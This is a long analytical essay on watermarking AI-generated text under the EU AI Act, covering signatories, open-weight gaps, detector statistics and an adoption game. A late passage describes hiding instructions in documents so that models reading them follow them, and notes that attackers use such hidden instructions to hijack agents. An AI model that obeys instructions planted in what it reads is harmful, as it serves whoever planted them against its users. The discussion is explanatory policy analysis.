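They must also provide a free detector. For free-form text, they may restrict it to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, because a weak detector can mislead the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted roughly this arrangement. The Code treats it as temporary, until more reliable methods become standard.

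### Why open weights escape the duty

The law firm Cooley reported in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025) that the Code's first draft, from December 2025, suggested encoding marks in the weights of open-weight models during training. The second draft, from March 2026, only "encouraged" developers of general-purpose models to mark at the model level, according to Cooley. The final text kept that wording.

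Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI generated content* attributes the retreat to the wording of the Act. Article 50 puts duties on the providers of AI systems, and a model is only one component of a system. A chatbot is a system, but a file of weights on a download site isn't, because somebody still has to add the software that runs it.

The guidelines treat open-source software the same way. A complete AI system released under an open-source licence has to mark its output like any other. A developer who releases only a model has no such duty, though the European Commission encourages developers to build in marking where this is feasible and proportionate. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", have a separate duty to reduce the dangers their models pose, and the Commission says marking may form part of that.

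Whether text from an open-weight model needs a mark therefore depends on who runs the model. A company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model and offers it to Europeans is the provider of a system and has to mark its text. It can do this fairly easily because it controls the sampler and Google has published the code for SynthID-Text. The model's origin makes no difference, so a French firm has the same duty whether it uses DeepSeek's weights or Mistral's.

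A student who runs the same weights on a laptop has no duty under the Act, because the guidelines list students using AI to write their homework as an example of personal use, which the Act exempts. The company behind a hosted chatbot still has to mark the homework, but there is no such company when the student runs the model locally. This is the gap in the law, and it is narrower than a blanket exemption for open models.

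A stricter rule would have closed only part of the gap, because fine-tuning weakens weight watermarks and people already have copies of unmarked models.

### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's list of signatories, as updated on 18 November 2026, has 266 organisations, of which 103 signed the part for providers. Those 103 include most of the large Western companies whose models generate text, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere.

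The total of 103 is a poor guide to text, however, because it includes Getty Images, the image-model company Black Forest Labs, the video company Synthesia, the airline Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona. Many of the rest are small firms that build on other companies' models.

The companies missing from the list matter more. They include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, the Chinese companies behind many of the leading open-weight models. The only well-known Chinese company on the list is Lenovo, which is mainly a computer maker. Amazon, Apple and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, are also missing.

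A company can decline to sign the Code without breaking the law. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies, and it can expect more requests for information. DeepSeek's own chatbot and Grok therefore still have to mark the text they write for people in the EU. We can't tell from the list of signatories whether they do, since a company might mark its text without signing. But a company that hasn't signed has made no public promise to supply a detector on the Code's terms, and a checker can't use a mark without a detector.

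Counting signatures also overstates coverage, because Meta, Mistral and Cohere all publish open-weight models as well as running their own services. Signing commits them to marking the text their own systems write, but only encourages them to build marking into the models themselves. Text that people generate by running Mistral's models on their own machines may therefore carry no mark.

### The Puccetti study and the shared verifier

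Someone checking a text without knowing which model wrote it may have to try every provider's detector. The European Commission paid for *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study of this and other technical problems. Puccetti completed it in January, five months before the final Code.

Puccetti, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, compares five approaches: watermarks, marks built into a model's weights, metadata, logs and detectors based on writing style. Several nearly meet individual requirements of the Act, but none meets all of them. Marks that survive heavy editing can be forged, while signed metadata and other methods that resist forgery are easy to remove.

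Combining a watermark with signed metadata doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone can delete the metadata and then edit the text without removing the provider's watermark. For open-weight models, Puccetti suggests putting marks in the weights, an idea that the Code's first draft included and the final version dropped.

The study concludes that current methods are effective, robust and reliable apart from a few weaknesses. That conclusion was optimistic even in January, and results published since then make it hard to defend for edited text.

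Puccetti describes two ways to let people check a text without trying every detector themselves. In the centralised version, a trusted authority runs one public website, which first looks for authentic metadata and, if there is none, passes the text to the detector of every provider that opts in. In the decentralised version, several trusted third parties run similar services, which would require less standardisation from the providers. Both versions require providers to cooperate with each other and with regulators.

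The Code adopted much of this. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can let outside services query their detectors through a standard interface, run a joint detector with other signatories, put a publicly readable signpost in the text that shows which detector to use, or propose an equally effective alternative.

Asking many detectors about one text creates a statistical problem. If a verifier queries 20 detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, the chance that at least one of them wrongly flags a human text is

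$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

if their errors are independent. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each detector would have to work at about 0.05%. If OpenAI's scores follow a bell curve, that stricter threshold would cut its detection rate for unedited psychology text from 80% to about 45% at 200 tokens, and from 95% to about 75% at 400.

A signpost avoids this because the checker runs only the detector that the signpost points to. But anyone who can read a signpost can also look for ways to remove it, so it would mostly help with text that nobody has tried to disguise. A shared verifier would make checking much easier, but each extra detector makes its results less reliable unless the thresholds rise.

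### China and California

China's rules on labelling AI content are broader than the EU's and work differently. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes the national standard, which has both visible and hidden labels. For text, the visible label is a written notice or a superscript. The hidden label can be in the file's metadata or in the content itself, such as a digital watermark.

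The regulation that goes with the standard took effect in September 2025. It requires the metadata label but only encourages watermarks in the content, so a Chinese chatbot can comply without changing how it samples tokens. Users can easily delete a visible notice, and copying and pasting the text removes the metadata.

California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but does not cover text.

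Neither place requires a statistical mark in text, so the EU's duty is the main legal reason for a company to add one. This matters most for the Chinese developers, because China's rules give them no reason to build a text watermark and the EU's rules apply to them only when they offer a finished system to Europeans.

### A rough estimate of the marked share

The share of AI text that carries a watermark depends on how much text each provider's models write, and companies rarely publish that. The estimate below uses assumed shares, so it is mainly useful for showing which unknowns matter most.

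Suppose that ChatGPT produces half of all AI text, Gemini and Claude together produce 20%, other hosted services produce 15%, and open-weight models that people run themselves produce the remaining 15%. Puccetti describes ChatGPT as the most widely used chat service, so giving it the largest share is reasonable, but one half is a guess. Suppose also that Gemini and Claude mark all their text and the other hosted services mark none, though both assumptions are slightly too extreme.

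The estimate also assumes that 10% of ChatGPT's text comes from the EU. About one person in eighteen lives there, but Europeans probably use AI more than the world average. The last column of the table raises the share of self-run open models to 40% and shrinks the other shares in proportion.

| Who marks | Marked share if self-run open models write 15% | Marked share if they write 40% |
|---|---|---|
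| Gemini and Claude everywhere, ChatGPT in the EU | 25% | 18% |
| Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT everywhere | 70% | 49% |
| All hosted services everywhere | 85% | 60% |

On these assumptions, most AI text in the world carries no mark, mainly because OpenAI marks only its EU users' text. If it marked everyone's, the marked share would nearly triple. Self-run open models, which some people cite as the reason watermarking can't work, limit how high the marked share could go but account for little of today's unmarked text.

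In the EU, by contrast, about 70% of AI text is marked if the mix of models is the same there and OpenAI's rollout reaches all its users. A teacher in Lisbon would therefore learn much more from a negative result than a teacher in Boston, if both had access to the detectors.

Better data on open models would narrow the range, but some measures of their popularity aren't useful here. Download counts, for example, include people who try a model once and don't reflect how much text a single company generates for millions of customers.

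Reports of companies adopting Chinese models need similar care. In November 2026 the news site The Record covered a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, who named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese open-weight models. The chairs were arguing that the trend is a security risk, and their list doesn't show how much text the models write. The text may also be marked, because a company that offers a chatbot to Europeans has to mark its answers whichever model it uses. Code written by a programming tool is exempt.

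### Editing after the mark

How much of a watermark a checker can still find depends on what people do with the text after a model writes it. Providers can't easily observe this because most editing happens after the text leaves their servers. Researchers can survey people about it, but students who reword AI essays to avoid detection have reason not to admit it.

Indirect signs are weak evidence of how much AI text carries a mark. The GitHub stars for the tool meant to remove Claude's watermark don't show that anyone ran it, and Aaronson's remark that most academic cheaters make little effort is an expert's impression, not a measurement.

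The estimate for the EU depends heavily on this unknown. Suppose that 70 of every 100 AI-written texts carry a mark, that all of them are 400 tokens long, and that detectors do as well as OpenAI's did in its editing test, which detected 92% of unchanged texts and 17% of texts after a quarter of the words had changed. Checkers who have every detector would then find about 64 of the 100 if nobody edits, about 54 if one user in five replaces a quarter of the words, and about 38 if half of users do.

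Widespread editing would therefore hurt a European checker about as much as a large increase in the use of open models. For a checker elsewhere, editing matters much less than the fact that most AI text never had a mark.

Schools may not have to wait for better numbers. Puccetti expects them to turn increasingly to closed AI systems whose logs tutors can read. When students work in such a system, the log shows what the model wrote, whether or not the text carries a watermark and however much the student changed it afterwards. The log doesn't cover an essay that a student wrote with another model at home.

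## Whether marking by some providers helps when others do not

The share of AI text that is watermarked can change, because providers decide whether to mark and users decide which provider to use. A provider that marks its text pays for the computing and engineering and may annoy some customers, while most of the benefit goes to teachers, editors and readers, who pay it nothing. If customers who object can switch to a rival that doesn't mark, each provider has a reason to wait for the others to start marking.

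### The adoption game

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a company that is alone in marking its text drives away users who fear the AI label and gains little, because preventing misuse mainly helps other people. They call this the competitive risk of watermarking. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) add in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that text moves between organisations, so the company that pays for the mark may not be the one that uses it.

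In an invented example, two equal providers, A and B, each earn 100 a year, and running a watermark costs a provider 2 a year. If only one of them marks its text, it loses customers worth 10 a year to the other. Each provider that marks also raises both companies' earnings by 5, for instance because the public trusts AI services a little more. Teachers and readers may gain far more than that, but neither company receives that benefit.

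| | B marks | B does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| A marks | A earns 108, B earns 108 | A earns 93, B earns 115 |
| A does not mark | A earns 115, B earns 93 | A earns 100, B earns 100 |

If B doesn't mark, A earns 100 by not marking and 93 by marking. If B marks, A earns 115 by not marking and 108 by marking. A therefore earns more by not marking whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which neither marks and both earn 100, although each would earn 108 if both marked.

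Write $b$ for the benefit that one provider's marking brings to each company, $c$ for the running cost and $L$ for the earnings a lone marker loses to its rival. Not marking is the best reply when

$$b < c + L$$

and both companies would still gain from marking together when $2b > c$. The example satisfies both conditions, since 5 is less than 12 and 10 is more than 2.

The result depends heavily on how many customers leave. If A lost customers worth only 2, marking would cost it 4 and return 5, so A would mark even if B never did.

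### What a fine or a joint promise changes

A fine makes it more expensive not to mark. In the example, marking costs A 12 and brings it a benefit of 5, so A starts marking once the fine it expects to pay exceeds 7. With a turnover of 500, A would face a maximum fine of 15 under the AI Act's 3% ceiling. If marking would lose A customers worldwide, A marks only if it thinks the chance of the maximum fine is close to 50%.

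The calculation changes if A can mark text for its EU users only. If they are a tenth of its users, and costs and benefits scale with the number of users, marking their text costs A a net 0.7 a year. The fine still depends on worldwide turnover, so about a one-in-twenty chance of being fined is enough to make marking worthwhile. Marking everyone else's text would cost another 6.3 a year and wouldn't reduce the fine. A provider that cares only about its own earnings would therefore mark text only for its EU users.

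Equal enforcement also reduces the number of customers who leave, because no hosted rival can lawfully offer European users unmarked text. Those users can still run an open-weight model themselves.

A and B could instead promise each other to mark everywhere. Each would be tempted to break the promise, since a company that secretly stops marking earns 115 instead of 108. If the other finds out and stops too, both fall back to 100, so the company that cheated gains 7 once and then loses 8 every year. The promise can last if both companies expect to stay in the market and can check on each other. Checking is difficult while every detector is private, but the shared detection promised by signatories of the EU's Code of Practice would make it easier.

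Companies outside the agreement weaken it but do not necessarily end it. A and B each gain 8 by marking together, so doing so still benefits them until outsiders take customers worth more than 8 from each.

Liu and colleagues doubted in 2025 that regulation alone would bring wide adoption, because laws apply only within their jurisdictions, unregulated competitors remain and people can run open models at home. European law has since partly weakened that argument by leading Anthropic and OpenAI to mark text within months of taking effect. However, OpenAI marks text by default only in the EU, much as the argument about jurisdiction would predict.

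### What economists have modelled

There are few formal models of this decision. Liu and Phan and their colleagues argue without a mathematical model, and the closest mathematical work addresses related problems.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models creators who decide whether to tell a platform that they used AI. The platform punishes concealment, but its detector makes mistakes, and viewers value content less once it has an AI label. In this model, disclosure is the best policy only when AI content is moderately valuable and saves creators a moderate amount. Requiring disclosure makes the platform more transparent but leaves creators as a group worse off. Similarly, writers who expect readers to think less of watermarked text have a reason to choose a model that doesn't watermark it.

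Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, model two competing AI companies, one of which trains a cheaper model on the other's output. Each user weighs quality against price. A user with sensitivity $s$ gets $sq - p$ from a model of quality $q$ and price $p$, and picks whichever model gives more. Their model contains no watermark, but it can accommodate one. If the better model carries a mark that costs each of its users an annoyance of $k$, a user stays with it only if

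$$s \ge \frac{p_1 - p_2 + k}{q_1 - q_2}$$

where 1 is the better, marked model and 2 is its unmarked rival. If sensitivities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mark drives away a share $k/(q_1-q_2)$ of all users. With an annoyance of 0.1, a quality gap of 2 means that 5% of users leave, and a gap of 0.5 means that 20% do.

A provider with a clear lead can therefore mark its text without losing many customers, while a provider with a close rival risks losing many more. The second provider could keep all its customers by cutting its price by $k$, but it would lose revenue. The assumption that all users mind the mark equally is unrealistic, since someone who writes code for their own use has little reason to care, while someone who passes off generated essays as their own has a strong reason.

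Sen and colleagues also prove that a large enough fine always deters the copying company when a regulator can reliably detect the copying. The same logic applies to a duty to mark text, but the regulator again needs access to the detector to tell whether a company complies.

### What users said and what they did

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed by OpenAI said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text and a rival didn't. The newspaper also described an earlier survey for OpenAI in which people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Both results fit the game, since people can want marking in general and still avoid the company that marks their own text.

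People can use a product less without leaving it. If the 30% cut their use by a third, ChatGPT would lose about a tenth of its use, which is the loss the example assumes for the only provider that marks its text. People also often overstate what they will do when their answer has no consequences for them.

Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 came close to a real test of the situation OpenAI's survey had asked about. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* noted at the time that OpenAI's marking focused on images and audio, so Claude's users had a prominent rival without a text watermark. Nemecek and colleagues call the announcement the largest test so far of how the public responds to AI watermarking, with thousands of people joining the online discussion within days.

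According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt*, many people who appeared to be paying customers posted on X that they had cancelled. But Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* found no evidence that the watermark was causing a material loss of subscribers. That was an early judgement, and posts on X can't show how large the loss was, because satisfied customers rarely announce that they're staying. The evidence suggests that the loss was smaller than the survey implied, but only Anthropic's subscriber figures could confirm this.

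Users objected for different reasons, and some objections may last longer than others. The most prominent complaint Nemecek and colleagues found was that a watermark inevitably damages code. Evidence can address this complaint, and their tests found an effect of at most three percentage points on one of two open models.

Other users feared for their reputation. Monash Lens' *“It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency”* describes people who worried that readers would see a mark and assume Claude had done all the work. Axios gave the example of press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate releases that people wrote. Better tests of quality won't reassure these users, and they could worry more as more employers and schools get access to detectors.

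Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon*, notes that Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024 with almost no controversy, although the product now has a billion users. Bergmann works for IBM, which signed the Code itself, but it is hard to dispute that Google's watermark attracted little public attention while Anthropic's became news. A mark that few people notice drives few people away, so the number who leave probably depends as much on publicity as on the mark.

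Anthropic responded to the protests partly by saying that other AI companies would also introduce marks because of EU law, the Korean newspaper Herald Economy reported. In terms of the game, Anthropic was telling customers that they would gain little by leaving.

In September, Bergmann expected most providers to follow Anthropic and mark text worldwide. In October, OpenAI made marking the default only in the EU. It described the technology as early and limited, which is reasonable grounds for caution. But a company that feared losing customers elsewhere would have made the same choice, so the decision alone doesn't show which concern mattered more.

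### How much AI text a checker would catch

The effect of partial adoption depends on four numbers. Write $m$ for the marked share, $r$ for the share of marked text that users reword, $d_0$ for the detection rate on unedited text and $d_1$ for the rate on reworded text. The share of all AI text that a checker with every detector would catch is

$$C = m\,\big[(1-r)\,d_0 + r\,d_1\big]$$

No published study supplies all four inputs, so this calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that 70% of AI text carries a mark, a rough estimate for the EU, and again that users reword a fifth of the marked text. For unedited text, it uses the 80% detection rate that OpenAI measured at 200 tokens instead of the 92% for 400-token passages. For reworded text, it keeps the 17% rate. The checker then catches 47% of AI text. The 17% comes from 400-token passages, so it is slightly too high, but correcting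 it would lower the total by only about a point.

Displacement to unmarked models matters less than the drop in marked text suggests. If every user who would have rewritten the text moves to an unmarked model instead, the marked share of AI text falls from 70% to 56%, but the share caught falls only from 47% to 45%, because the detector was already missing most of these users' text.

Losing other customers reduces detection much more, because each unedited text that moves to an unmarked model lowers the total caught by almost five times as much as a reworded one. If a random 30% of all marked text moved, the share caught would fall to 33%. A provider that wants its watermark to be useful should therefore worry most about ordinary customers who leave because they are irritated.

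The table changes one input at a time. The last column gives the chance that a text that no detector flagged is AI-written, assuming that AI wrote 40% of the texts and that the detectors together wrongly flag 1% of human-written ones.

| Change from the starting values | AI text caught | Unflagged text that is AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 26% |
| Every rewording user leaves | 45% | 27% |
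| Marked share 25% | 17% | 36% |
| Marked share 85% | 57% | 22% |
| Nobody rewords | 56% | 23% |
| Half of marked text reworded | 34% | 31% |
| Detection of unedited text 39% | 24% | 34% |
| Detection of unedited text 95% | 56% | 23% |
| Detection of reworded text 34% | 50% | 25% |

The marked share has the largest effect. The 25% in the table is a rough estimate of the worldwide marked share under OpenAI's current EU-only default, and 70% is the estimate if OpenAI marked everywhere. On these assumptions, that change by OpenAI alone would raise the share caught worldwide from 17% to 47%.

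The detection rate for unedited text matters nearly as much. Nemecek and colleagues measured the 39% rate for SynthID-Text at 200 tokens, and it halves the total.

Doubling the detection rate for reworded text adds only two or three points, even though much of the research aims mainly to make watermarks survive paraphrase. The gain is small because the calculation assumes that few people reword. If users reworded half of the marked text, the same improvement would add six points.

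The calculation's biggest weakness is that it counts a careless blog post the same as a forged medical notice. The people most determined to do harm are probably also the most likely to use an unmarked model.

### Where partial coverage is enough

Some uses of a watermark require detecting only a reasonable sample of AI text. The clearest case is filtering training data. Developers worry about model collapse, a loss of quality that can occur when they train models on text from earlier models. Liu and colleagues point out that a provider can use its own watermark to remove its own output from the text it collects. The provider can keep the detector private, and the mark doesn't need to survive heavy editing, because text that people have reworked may be better training material.

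At the detection rates above, a provider filtering a large collection of text would remove about two-thirds of its own output and lose 1% of the human writing, which is a small loss at that scale. The filter wouldn't remove other companies' output unless they shared their detectors. If the provider had calibrated its detector badly, the filter could discard far more of certain kinds of human text.

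This use gives a provider a private reason to mark. In the game, the gain offsets part of the provider's cost $c$, which may help explain why a company would mark without being forced to. Liu and colleagues warn, however, that a dishonest provider could recognise its own answers in a blind test, such as a website where people vote on anonymous models, and raise its score.

#### Measuring how much text is AI-written

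Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, argue that watermarks are better suited to measuring a whole body of text than to judging single documents. They compare this to wastewater testing, which health officials use to track how far a disease has spread without diagnosing anyone. A university could learn how much of its students' work comes from AI and change its assessments without accusing anyone.

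If detectors flag a share $F$ of all texts and wrongly flag a share $f$ of human ones, the AI-written share is

$$a = \frac{F - f}{C - f}$$

With the starting values above, detectors would flag 19.5% of texts, and the formula would recover the assumed 40%. With a sample of 10,000 texts, the estimate would typically be within about one percentage point of the true value, even though the detectors miss more than half of the AI text.

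The estimate depends on $C$, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose users reword half of the marked text but the analyst still assumes a fifth. Detectors would flag 14.2% of texts, and the analyst would report that AI wrote 29% when the true figure is 40%. Susser and colleagues say that watermark detection is largely calibrated by design because the provider controls both the marking and the detector. That holds fairly well for false positives, but the provider doesn't control how many people edit the text or use another model.

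Changes over time can mislead in the same way. If the marked share rose from 25% to 70% because OpenAI began marking everywhere, the flagged share would rise from about 7% to 19.5% even if AI use stayed the same. An analyst can still report a lower bound without guessing $C$. If detectors flag 19.5% of texts and wrongly flag 1% of human ones, AI must have been involved in writing at least 19% of the texts.

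Measuring whole populations also gives people less reason to evade detection. Susser and colleagues argue that users gain little from removing a mark if nobody will punish them for leaving it in. Providers may object less to publishing an overall figure than to labelling each customer's text.

Someone still has to supply a representative sample, and a platform may not want to. A music service, for example, could save on licence fees by carrying AI-generated songs and might prefer not to publish how many it carries. Universities and preprint servers have better reasons to cooperate. The preprint server arXiv restricted survey and position papers in computer science in 2025 after a surge in AI-written submissions, and Susser and colleagues suggest that watermark counts could provide better evidence for such decisions.

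They also expect marking by a few large providers to be enough for this purpose, because they think self-run models produce only a trace amount of text. That is plausible for now, but nobody has measured the share, and it could grow as open models improve.

#### Catching careless copying

To catch students who paste in a chatbot's answer, a school needs watermarks only from the services that most careless students use, and it can check more than one essay per student.

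Suppose a student hands in five unedited essays from a marked model, and the detector has an 80% chance of catching each one. It will flag at least two of the five 99% of the time. An honest student who hands in five essays has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of two. Requiring two flags before acting therefore lowers detection only slightly and protects honest students far better than acting on one.

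These figures assume that errors on different essays are independent. They won't be if a student's subject or set phrases happen to produce the word choices the key favors, or if the student uses a marked model to translate essays they wrote themselves. Two flags are a good reason to talk to the student, and the conversation can establish how the student used the model, which the detector can't.

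Students who know about the watermark can switch to an unmarked model, and more of them may do so once a school starts punishing students. Schools can therefore catch careless copying most easily when they check occasionally and few students try to avoid detection.

### Where partial coverage fails

Someone running a fraud or influence campaign chooses tools in advance and has good reason to avoid any that mark their output. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* notes that malicious users in general may prefer a model that isn't known to carry a watermark. Monash Lens expects companies outside the EU's reach to keep offering unmarked services, alongside the open models that anyone can run.

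Marking by many providers barely helps against scam or political comment campaigns, because a campaign needs only one unmarked model that writes well enough. These messages don't require the best model, and they are often too short for a detector to find the mark even when a marked model writes them.

Susser and colleagues reply that a watermark can be useful without stopping everyone, since the extra trouble of avoiding it discourages some people and slows others down. That is a fair argument about opportunists, but it has little force against an organised group that already runs its own software, because such a group can leave the mark out with no extra effort.

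Screening a platform for rare watermarked texts also produces false alarms. In an example from Phan and colleagues, one document in 1,000 is watermarked, and the detector flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Among a million documents, it flags 900 watermarked ones and 999 unmarked ones, so more than half of the flags are wrong. The flags might still help moderators decide what to look at first, but they would be a poor basis for deleting posts automatically.

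Liu and colleagues propose a way to detect some deliberate misuse without the provider's help. The owner of a document, such as a teacher or a conference organiser, hides an instruction in it for models to write in a detectable pattern. If a student or a peer reviewer pastes the document into a chatbot, the answer carries that pattern, even if the chatbot's provider never marks its text.

Hidden instructions in a document work only when the user gives the document to a model and the model follows them. An influence campaign writes its own prompts and doesn't use anyone else's marked document. Developers also train models to ignore hidden instructions, because attackers use them to hijack AI agents, so the method may become less reliable as models get safer.

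### Whether a missing mark misleads

Partial marking could make matters worse if people treat unmarked text as human. Susser and colleagues raise this worry about social media, where casual readers may assume that any post without a flag is real. According to Monash Lens, people who know how to avoid the mark may find it easier to escape suspicion once schools and employers see watermark detection as the authoritative test.

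With the starting values above, a text that no detector flags still has a 26% chance of being AI-written, down from 40% before the check. Among 1,000 texts, the detectors would miss 211 of the 400 that AI wrote. Of those 211, about 120 came from models that don't mark their text, 45 were marked and unedited, and 46 were marked and then reworded.

Better watermarking would reduce the problem but wouldn't remove it. Even if every hosted service marked its text, nobody reworded it, and detectors caught 95% of it, an unflagged text would still have about a one in nine chance of being AI-written.

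The chance that an unflagged text is AI-written depends more on the share of texts AI writes than on any property of the watermark. If AI writes 10% of texts, that chance is only 6%. If AI writes 70%, it rises to 55%, and the lack of a flag then gives little assurance that a person wrote the text.

Whether a clean result does harm depends on what the reader would have done without the detector. A reader who would have trusted every text now accepts 211 of the 400 AI-written ones instead of all of them. A reader who used to check every text by other means, but now skips those checks when the detector finds nothing, accepts 211 that a careful check might have caught. The danger is therefore greatest for editors, examiners and fact-checkers, who already have other ways of checking.

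Those readers can avoid most of the harm by keeping their other checks and reading a negative result narrowly. A detector can accurately report "no OpenAI watermark found", but no watermark detector can show that a person wrote the text. Platforms could also publish an estimate of how much of their text is AI-written, as Susser and colleagues suggest, so that readers remain somewhat sceptical of unflagged posts.
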